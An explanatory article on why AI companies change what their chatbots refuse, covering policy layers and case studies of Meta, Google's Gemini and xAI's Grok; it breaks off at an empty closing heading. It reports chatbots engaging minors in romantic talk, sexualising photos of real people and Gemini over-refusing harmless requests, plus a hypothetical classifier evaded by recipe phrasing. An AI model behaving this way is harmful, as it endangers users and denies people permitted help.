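# Why AI companies change what their models refuse: press scandals, legal liability and risk assessment

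## What is a refusal policy, and who can change it?

A refusal policy is the set of rules and systems that determine which requests an AI model declines, redirects or answers only in part. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write plausible replies to whatever a user types. Without further work, these models will attempt almost any request, including one for instructions to build a bomb. The companies that sell them therefore work hard to decide what the models should refuse and to make them refuse it.

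AI companies often change what their models refuse. A chatbot may decline a question one month and answer it the next, and the company may not announce the change. The three common explanations are that companies react to bad press, fear lawsuits and penalties, or have revised their own estimate of the harm. Choosing between these explanations takes some care because "the policy" is half a dozen different things, each written by different people.

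### Six layers and one question about poison

A novelist planning a murder scene asks a chatbot how foxglove poisoning works and how long the victim would take to collapse.

Before she types anything, she has accepted a usage policy, the published contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, and "acceptable use policy" is another name for a usage policy. Bans on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Only eight policies explicitly mentioned medical advice, and only seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI 46 and the startup Writer 14. Klyman found that developers decided alone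 what counted as acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Both larger companies have since rewritten their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' tracking page *Anthropic API usage policy*. Both policies prohibit developing weapons, and Anthropic's adds "dangerous materials". Neither forbids writing a novel about a poisoner. A usage policy binds the user but doesn't itself make the model decline a question, so the company enforces it through the other layers.

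A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. OpenAI has published versions of its own, the Model Spec, since 2024. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to withhold "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful activities. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should keep to neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions and calculations. So the novelist should learn what foxglove does to the heart and what her victim would feel, but not how to extract the toxin or what dose to give a man of a given weight. Explaining that it is for a book will not help, since OpenAI allows no exception for context here. If she wrote that she wanted to poison her husband, the model should refuse even facts that it would give to anyone else. When intent is unclear, the model should normally assume the best, and it should never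 question her motives to decide whether to answer.

The company still has to decide whether "how long until he collapses" is a neutral fact or a calculation. It does this in its internal content standards, the longer and usually unpublished instructions for the people who write and grade example answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it has more detailed policies than the Model Spec and keeps some of them confidential, partly because a precise account of what a model must not reveal can itself be dangerous. If the standards are strict, graders will mark down the answer that the novelist wanted.

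Developers then train the model on many examples, adjusting it towards the answers that received good grades. Klyman notes that many developers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of this kind, as a way to reduce outputs that would break their usage policies. The method is imprecise. A model trained on many refusals involving the word "poison" may refuse the novelist's request even though no document requires it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from the written rules: training can lag behind the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it can never cover every situation. Companies can also change how a finished model behaves without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

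Companies also use classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic's system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from responding at all. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes similar real-time checks on text, images and audio. A classifier for chemical weapons could block the foxglove question even though the main model was ready to answer it. Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. It also invites some users to apply for adjusted safeguards through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but neither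 programme is meant for crime writers.

Account enforcement is the last layer, and it deals with patterns more than with single messages. Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit her access, suspend her or close the account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. One question about foxglove is unlikely to attract attention, but fifty questions about undetectable poisons over a month might. A ban in effect refuses everything the user would have asked afterwards. After banning accounts, Anthropic uses what its investigators found to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, according to its *Threat intelligence*.

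### The text and the model can change separately

Outsiders mostly see the published documents, and these are an unreliable guide to what the model does.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a usage policy that barred tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The new policy did not change what ChatGPT refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour, although some lawyers had celebrated the policy as a ban on legal advice by chatbot. Lawyers interviewed for the article saw the new wording as an attempt to move responsibility onto users. The text now in force is narrower and covers people who build or offer tools that give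 such advice to others.

The reverse happened in June 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, not to change what the model would say. The usage policy's changelog has no entry for that month or for several months before and after.

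The usage policy changelog also has no entries between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026. In that time, OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least twice, in December and August, and replaced the main model in ChatGPT several times.

A company may change its written policy before or after it changes the model. OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. But on 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, then a standard ChatGPT model, to respond better to users in distress, and on 27 October it published expanded guidance on mental health, one of several revisions in that area. Anyone who dates a change by its published text can therefore be wrong by weeks, and may attribute the change to an event that happened after the engineers had finished.

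### Who has a say

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. OpenAI reports that dozens have contributed text and that many more weigh in from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs. Representatives of several of these groups approve the final version. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the internal standards for its chatbots.

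Each group probably brings a different concern to the foxglove question. Lawyers will consider how the answer would read in court, and press officers how it would look in a screenshot. Product managers hear from novelists whom the model lectured. Safety researchers can test whether the answer would help a poisoner, and public policy staff have to explain it to legislators. Their influence probably differs by layer. Lawyers can be expected to read every line of a usage policy because it is a contract, while engineers and enforcement staff are more likely to decide how a classifier is set. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which designs the usage policy and helps to shape training, draws on experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. That list doesn't include lawyers or press officers, but it covers only the team's members, not everyone they consult.

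Customers have some control too. OpenAI sorts the rules in the Model Spec by authority, and a business that builds an app on its models can override many of the defaults. The developer of a homework app could tell the model not to discuss murder at all. No customer can lift the rule against dangerous instructions, because it belongs to the highest level, called "root".

Companies tend to give general reasons for their revisions. Anthropic attributed the changes in its *Usage policy update* (2025) to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its enforcement priorities. OpenAI says that most Model Spec updates come from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in its safety policies, and new products. Neither company mentions a newspaper story or a lawsuit, but "public feedback" is broad enough to include both.

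### Two errors and three pressures

A refusal policy can lead to two kinds of error. A false refusal is when the model declines a request it should have answered, such as when it tells the novelist only to seek help. A harmful answer is when the model answers a request it should have declined or redirected, such as when it tells a real poisoner what dose to use. Companies measure false refusals as well as harmful answers. For example, Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, a 2024 model family, which describes tests of how often the model refused harmless prompts.

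No company can eliminate both errors, because the novelist and the poisoner can type the same words. Suppose a thousand people ask for the same dangerous detail and one of them means to hurt someone with it. Refusing everyone stops that person, if he can't find the information elsewhere, but disappoints the other 999. Answering everyone helps the 999 but also helps him. Better models and classifiers can pick up more clues from the rest of the conversation, but some requests will remain impossible to tell apart, and for those the company has to choose which error it prefers. Calibration here means how closely the strictness of refusals matches the actual risk and value of the requests. A well-calibrated policy would allow most questions about the symptoms of foxglove poisoning and be very strict about making nerve gas.

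Three pressures affect that choice. A press scandal is prominent negative coverage of something a model did or was allowed to do. Liability exposure is the damages, penalties, court orders and legal costs that a company can expect from its model's answers. Risk assessment is the company's own estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, based on tests, usage data or expert advice. In the foxglove case, a newspaper might print the chat log after a real poisoning, the victim's family might sue, or toxicologists working for the company might find that the model's answers provide much more than a library does. Any of these could lead to the same new refusal, and a single death could lead to all three within a week.

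OpenAI has put two of the three reasons in writing. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The October version uses the same words. OpenAI's announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and its March 2026 account of how it writes the document mention the licence to operate but leave out the rest of the phrase.

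OpenAI lists its legal position and its reputation beside the prevention of harm. There is good reason to believe it, because a company gains little by inventing a self-interested motive for its rules. That makes the list better evidence than most corporate statements about safety, and it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's refusals reflect risk assessment alone. How much weight each goal carries is less clear. OpenAI admits that the goals can conflict, and it describes them as a guide for resolving ambiguity in the rules, not as direct instructions to the model. A concern for reputation can also favour answering, since a chatbot that lectures novelists about foxglove can attract bad press.

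## How can one tell which pressure caused a change?

OpenAI lists harm, legal trouble and reputation together as concerns behind its rules, but this doesn't explain why it changed any particular rule. To find out, one has to look at when the change came, how much it covered, where it applied, how long it lasted and what people at the company wrote about it.

Suppose a chatbot used to give foxglove doses and now refuses. The table shows what one would expect to find if each pressure were the only cause. These expectations come from reasoning about how newsrooms, courts and safety teams work, not from measurement.

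| | Press scandal | Liability exposure | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Days after the story, or just before it if a reporter has asked for comment | Around a lawsuit, a ruling or the date a law takes effect; sometimes before any publicity | After a test result or expert review, or at the launch of a more capable model; often before any publicity |
| **Scope** | The publicised example and close variants | The conduct or people that the law covers, such as minors | The whole class of harm, including poisons no newspaper has mentioned |
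| **Place** | Worldwide | Only where the law applies | Worldwide |
| **Durability** | Fades when attention moves on | Lasts as long as the law or the case | Lasts until the evidence or the safeguards change |
| **Paper trail** | Messages from press staff, an apology, a statement to a reporter | Revised terms, compliance notices, court filings | Test reports, thresholds set in advance, advice from outside experts |

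Each of these tests can mislead. A company may apply one state's law everywhere because running a single system is cheaper. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, mention a privacy case in Illinois that Meta settled for $650 million. In November 2021, eight months after the court approved the settlement, Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook outside Illinois too, although the settlement concerned only that state.

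Scope can also mislead, because engineers can block a phrase in an afternoon but may need weeks to retrain a model. A block on the word "foxglove" might be a token gesture to a newspaper or a stopgap while they build something broader, so it's worth checking again a month or two later. Durability takes the longest to observe, but it is hard to fake. If the company quietly drops the rule once the headlines have stopped, and has run no new tests, bad press is the most likely explanation.

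### One death can produce all three pressures

It is hard to tell mainly because the pressures often arrive together. Suppose a man poisons his wife after asking a chatbot about doses. On Monday a newspaper prints the conversation. On Tuesday her family sues and attaches the full log. On Wednesday engineers read the log and find that their classifier missed every message because he had phrased his questions as a recipe. If the model declines such questions by Friday, the news story, the lawsuit and the engineers' finding could each explain the change.

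One pressure can also lead to another. News coverage can prompt other families to see a lawyer, and lawsuits generate news coverage. The company can learn new facts about its own model from either one. A change attributed to the press may therefore have happened because the company was embarrassed, or because it learned something true from a newspaper and revised its estimate of the danger.

One test is whether the company would have made the same change if one of its own testers had found the failure, with no story and no lawsuit. Nobody can observe that directly, but the company may have found similar failures before, and whether it fixed them is evidence. If staff had known about the recipe trick since January and acted only after Monday's story, new information is a poor explanation for the change. New information is a much better explanation if they had fixed three similar tricks that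 no reporter ever heard of.

### Why timing alone is weak evidence

Companies revise their rules so often that some changes will come a few days after a news story by coincidence. People often infer from the timing alone that the story caused the change.

Suppose a company changes some rule every 30 days on average, without regard to the news. In the 3 days after a randomly chosen date, the expected number of changes is 3/30, or 0.1. If changes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none is e^(−0.1), about 90%, so the chance of at least one is about 10%.

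The 10% chance of a coincidence rises to 37% if the window is 14 days instead of 3. Someone who examines ten scandals, each with a 3-day window, has a 63% chance of finding at least one coincidence. A refusal policy also has six layers, and if each changed every 30 days, the chance of a change somewhere within 3 days of a single story would be 45%. Real changes don't arrive at a steady rate either. They probably cluster around the launch of new models, which is also when reporters pay most attention, and that makes coincidences even more likely.

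The subject of a change helps a great deal in identifying the event that prompted it. If one change in twenty concerns poisons, the chance that a poison rule changes by coincidence within 3 days of a poisoning story is about 0.5%. A change on the same subject soon after an event is therefore good evidence that the event mattered, but it doesn't show whether the company was worried about bad press, a lawsuit from the family or further poisonings.

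A short window also misses slow causes, such as a settlement that leads to a change eight months later. And it can make a news story look like the cause of a change that was already under way, since OpenAI drafts some of its Model Spec up to three months before its models follow it. One remedy is to study many events at once, as researchers have done with news coverage and social media rules.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

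Internal documents disclosed in court are the best evidence. Employees wrote them for each other, usually before the dispute began, and a court can make a company hand over documents it would prefer to keep private. They are still a biased sample, partly because each side quotes the lines that help it. Advice from lawyers is usually privileged, so the company can withhold it, and the documents that emerge tend to understate legal motives. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also write less down. These documents mostly come to light where somebody has sued, which is where liability exposure was already highest.

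The next source of evidence is what the company said at the time of the change. In release notes, changelogs and replies to reporters, a company commits to a date and a reason before it knows how the matter will end. But it chooses which reason to give, and usually chooses one that makes it look good, such as having found the problem in testing rather than in a newspaper. An unflattering statement, such as OpenAI's remark about protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, deserves more trust.

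Explanations given later, in interviews or testimony, are less reliable. They can be franker because less is at stake, but people tend to remember having had good reasons. An executive defending a lawsuit will want to say that safety came first, and a former employee with a grievance may want to say that it didn't.

Plaintiffs' allegations are weaker evidence still. Lawyers write a complaint to win the case, and no court has tested its claims when it is filed. Plaintiffs gain from arguing that a company knew of a danger and put profit first, so they are likely to treat any later restriction as an admission. Some claims about OpenAI's internal decisions are still in dispute. But a complaint may also quote chat logs or company messages at length, and a reader can treat those quotations as documents, bearing in mind that the plaintiff's side selected them.

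Comparing a company with its rivals doesn't require trusting anyone's account of why it changed a refusal. If a company adds a refusal after a scandal, and two rivals with no scandal or lawsuit add the same one in the same month, the scandal probably wasn't necessary. But the rivals may be reacting to the scandal too, since they read the same newspapers, operate under the same laws and hire each other's staff. This evidence comes last only because a truly unaffected company is so hard to find, and a good comparison would be stronger evidence than any executive's recollection.

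### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must describe the "material" risks they face in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. These disclosures, called "risk factors", look like ideal evidence because they are dated and public, and a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit or a penalty.

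Allmendinger and colleagues tested how closely company filings follow events. They collected 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had contributed to some harm, from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two of Anthropic's Claude models sorted both sets into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information, and the researchers checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event, so they could see whether the company had already warned of that type of risk, and whether in its next filing it warned of that risk or reported the incident itself.

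In 950 cases, half of the total, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In only 99 cases, about 5%, did the company disclose the risk for the first time after the incident, and in seven it dropped an earlier disclosure.

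Companies also rarely adapted a warning to the incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that referred to the particular technology, product or harm. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 companies through the next 12 months of filings and found a similar rate, with 1.3% leading to a disclosure about the incident itself.

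The data also contain an example of the timing problem. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time. In 98% of them, another company had already had an incident of that type. This doesn't prove that companies learn from each other's troubles, because such incidents were so frequent that almost any date would have followed one. Only 6% of the first disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. About 94% came in 2023 or later, across many types of risk at once, which the researchers attribute to a shared shock, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

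Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who could make them pay. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The study is a limited guide to refusals because its databases depend on media coverage, so they usually miss incidents that no reporter noticed. It also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

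Anthropic published its first set of risk factors on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned share sale. They fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

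Several of the warnings concern refusals, directly or indirectly. Anthropic told investors that its business would suffer if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse. It also said that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could raise the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". All three pressures appear in that phrase. Anthropic added that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, a rival with no scandal is a poor comparison, because it has reason to react to another company's scandal.

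The legal warnings are more specific. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the contractual limits on what customers can claim from Anthropic may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an AI agent causes harm while working on its own. The company said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. It also disclosed that people had used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, despite its safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

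A company's fear for its reputation doesn't show whether it will refuse more requests or fewer. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it kept that restriction. Nolan quotes the company's warning that the resulting dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide.

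A company that fears a backlash does not always change its model. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, warned in its prospectus that Grok's ability to make "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" could lead to reputational damage and a backlash from users or advertisers. In the same document, SpaceX described Grok's "Spicy" image mode as a feature that gave users more flexibility.

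Companies also have reason to list every risk they can think of, since an investor who loses money may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Writing for investors may also distort a company's account of its motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, its filing understates risk assessment as a motive.

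A risk factor therefore shows that a company was worried about a danger by a certain date. It seldom mentions a particular refusal, and it doesn't show who asked for the change or what they had just read. The date can still be useful, because a company that has warned investors that its chatbot might help a poisoner can't plausibly claim that it added a later restriction because it had only just noticed the danger.

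## What do AI companies change after a press scandal?

Reporters usually ask an AI company about one particular answer its model gave. Suppose a reporter gets a chatbot to explain how much foxglove would kill a man, then emails the conversation to the company and gives it two days to respond. The press office can't answer alone, so it forwards the conversation to policy staff, engineers and lawyers. In those two days, they have to find out whether the model still gives that answer, whether the company's internal standards allow it, and what they can change before the story runs.

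After a press scandal, an AI company can delete a passage from its content standards, add a line to the system prompt, tighten a classifier or switch off the whole feature, because retraining the model would take too long. The press office then tells the reporter that the company has dealt with the problem. Later, engineers retrain the model, build a way to estimate users' ages or redesign the product. That work sometimes replaces the stopgap, and sometimes the company relaxes the stopgap once fewer people are watching.

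Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of launching it, because users had got it to post racist messages. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five turns, a day after the New York Times published a long exchange in which the bot told a reporter it loved him. Four days later, the company raised the limit to six.

### Meta's chatbot standards

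On 14 August 2025, the news agency Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal standards for its assistant, Meta AI, and its many chatbots with personalities of their own. The document ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried Reuters' findings.

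Much of the document made fine distinctions between what the model could and could not produce. If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless, the model could refuse by showing her with an enormous fish instead. If a user asked for a picture of a man disembowelling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it.

The passages that caused the scandal allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, and Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children before the story came out. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". But the text gave examples of both allowed and banned replies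 and specified an age, which looks more like a deliberate decision than a mistake.

Meta deleted only some of the passages that Reuters had flagged, according to Stone, and it declined to provide the new version of its rules. Reuters had also found rules that let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people" or, with a disclaimer, an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had chlamydia. Meta had no comment on either example, so both permissions may have stayed in force.

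Reuters published a second story on the same day. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, Hendrix (2025) recounts that Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man with a cognitive impairment, died of injuries he suffered on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real woman. The chatbot had given him an address. Deleting the passages about children did not protect people like him.

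About two weeks later, by 30 August, Meta had announced a broader restriction. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025), its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help instead. It also cut teenagers off from characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them only bots for education and creativity. Stephanie Otway, another Meta spokesperson, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes".

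A story about romance can't by itself explain Meta's new rule on eating disorders. On 28 August Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, had published tests in which Meta's AI companions readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta could hardly have designed its limits in a day or two, so it either knew of these findings in advance or had started work for other reasons, such as pressure from politicians or the lawsuit a family had just filed against OpenAI over their son's suicide.

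The interim limits covered much more of the underlying risk to teenagers than the deletion did. But they did not address another Common Sense Media finding, that the companions pretended to be real people, which was also the danger in Wongbandue's case.

### What Meta's own staff had said

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. Through the case he obtained internal messages about Meta's chatbots, and these messages became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had approved giving minors access to chatbot companions despite safety staff's warnings that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

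The full report, which LexisNexis republished, quotes several of the messages. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its position around choice and "non-censorship".

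New Mexico's lawyers selected these messages, and Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. Zuckerberg wrote none of those cited in the filing. In one, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with under-age characters. No one has shown that he knew of the passages Reuters later printed. But the messages show that senior safety staff had warned about the danger of sexualising minors more than 18 months before Meta deleted anything.

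Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, had warned colleagues before the scandal that a backlash was inevitable. He worried that sexual conversation might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for, and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" His argument about the company's reputation did not prevail until a reporter asked questions.

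People outside Meta had also warned it. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and that some played under-age characters. According to the newspaper, Meta responded by blocking sexual role-play with its main assistant on accounts registered to minors. The change closely matched the reported example, but Meta's written rules still allowed romantic talk with children for another four months. Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots well before the Reuters story, and afterwards he wrote to urge it "again".

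New information is therefore a weak explanation for the deletion in August. The executives who ordered it may not have read the passages before the reporter revealed them, and may have been shocked, but they already knew about the general problem.

The New Mexico case also made some of Meta's test results public. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on them in February, two weeks into the trial. If Meta held the product back because of the tests, its own risk assessment worked in that case without press pressure, though it had not worked for the companions that teenagers were already using.

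### Lawyers approved the rules and a reporter changed them

The approval by Meta's legal staff is some evidence that the company worried more about press coverage than lawsuits, but it could also be read in other ways.

The lawyers may have approved the 200-page document without weighing every example. They may have objected and been overruled, and legal privilege would probably keep outsiders from finding out. Or they may have thought the passages were defensible. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that there were no legal answers yet on how producing troubling material differs from letting a user post it. A lawyer who approves a rule while the law is unsettled may mean only that nothing clearly forbids it. According to a note accompanying the standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

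On any of these readings, the threat of liability was too vague to change the rule. New Mexico had sued Meta over child safety before the companions came out in early 2024, so Meta approved and kept these permissions while the lawsuit was under way. The complaint was about Facebook and Instagram in general, and a court might take years to reach any particular sentence in the chatbot rules, but Reuters asked about specific sentences and was going to publish them within days.

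Liability probably mattered more later. In January 2026, the week before the messages became public and less than two weeks before the trial, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. It had also asked the court to keep mentions of chatbots out of the trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who once defended Meta, called that request "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026). The timing of the removal suggests the approaching trial played a part. But Meta was already rebuilding the product, having announced parental controls for the companions in October 2025 and so reversed the decision its staff had attributed to Zuckerberg. A smaller rival, Character.AI, barred minors from open-ended chat the following month.

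The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a trial in two parts. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Those violations concerned what Meta had told young users about the risks of its platforms, not the chatbot standards. The judge then heard further evidence and ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. Only one short finding in the factual sections on harm deals with chatbots, and it rests on an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents could use them for sexualised conversations.

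KSL NewsRadio reported that the order requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots. Meta has said it will appeal, according to DW. A year earlier, the company had already disowned its rule allowing such interactions, so the order mainly prevents it from quietly restoring that rule while the order stands. The order is due to last five years and applies only in New Mexico, as one would expect of a change that comes from a court.

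Others have accused Meta of a similar pattern in its social media apps. *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, as saying that Meta introduced protections for children because of public pressure, not concern. Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, told a federal court in California that the company takes children's mental health seriously and "tries to act" on it. These are predictable claims from a campaigner and a defence lawyer. The chatbot messages are better evidence, and they fit Berkman's account of the August deletion more closely than Schmidt's.

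### Google stops drawing people

Google's case from February 2024 has fewer competing explanations. Its chatbot Gemini had been able to create pictures of people for about three weeks when users began to post strange results, including black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Others complained that Gemini refused to draw white people at all. On 21 February Google admitted that some of Gemini's historical pictures were inaccurate, and the next day it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

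Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure a day later. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of a footballer may not want only one kind of face. The tuning made no exception for cases where a range was plainly wrong, such as a historical army. Raghavan also admitted that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and had refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

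Part of the scandal was about false refusals, but Google's first remedy was to refuse far more. Gemini now declined even requests that raised no question of historical accuracy, such as a picture of a nurse for a school poster. Google presumably knew this was excessive, but it had no quick way to separate the bad pictures from the good ones, and a complete stop guaranteed that nobody could post another embarrassing example.

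Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he hoped to restore the feature that generated pictures of people within weeks. Six months later, on 28 August, Google announced that it would return, at first for paying customers, with a new image model called Imagen 3. Google kept some limits, including bans on realistic pictures of identifiable people and on any pictures of children.

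Among well-known cases, Google's pause is about the closest to a change caused by bad publicity alone. No regulator or court had told Google to stop, a wrongly drawn soldier created little legal risk, and Google did not claim that its tests had found the pictures dangerous. The pause came within days of the first complaints and applied everywhere. The publicity also led to a real repair, since Google ended the pause by replacing the model with a better one rather than simply waiting for people to lose interest.

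### Grok and the regulators

The Grok case began in late December 2025. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, worked inside X, the social network that xAI also owned. Users found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or less, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the photographs were of children. Newspapers around the world covered the story in the first days of January. xAI answered reporters' requests for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

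Regulators were involved almost from the start. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, urgently contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on the 11th, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th. On 14 January, California's attorney general also announced an investigation. The same day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including subscribers.

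After the first change, Grok would still undress strangers in pictures, but only for paying users, which the British government called insulting to the victims. The second change restricted what users could request. X said it would also block the creation of new pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

The best evidence about motive is that the block applied only where the pictures were illegal, which is what one would expect from a company that feared penalties. A company that had decided the pictures were harmful would have little reason to allow them wherever they were legal, and one worried only about its reputation would gain little from doing so, since a picture made in one country can cause outrage in another. Newspapers still mattered, because regulators and ministers learned much of what they knew from press reports and from the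 posts themselves. But about a week of very bad coverage produced only a paywall, and the broader block came after two countries had cut off access to Grok and a regulator with the power to fine X had opened a case.

The January restrictions applied mainly to Grok on X, where the pictures were public. In the following days, reporters could still produce sexualised images of real people with the separate Grok app. The restrictions fit the publicised example of public humiliation on a social network better than the underlying risk that anyone can make such a picture and send it to a victim's school or employer.

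The first restriction did not match the danger in any of these three cases. Meta removed a few passages and left related ones alone, Google refused every picture of a person, and X began by changing who could make requests. Each company started with a change it could make in days, and the scope of that change depended more on which controls were available than on how much harm the model could cause. The later changes were better targeted, but Google's took six months, and Meta was still working on new companions for teenagers in January 2026.

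### How often does publicity lead to a change?

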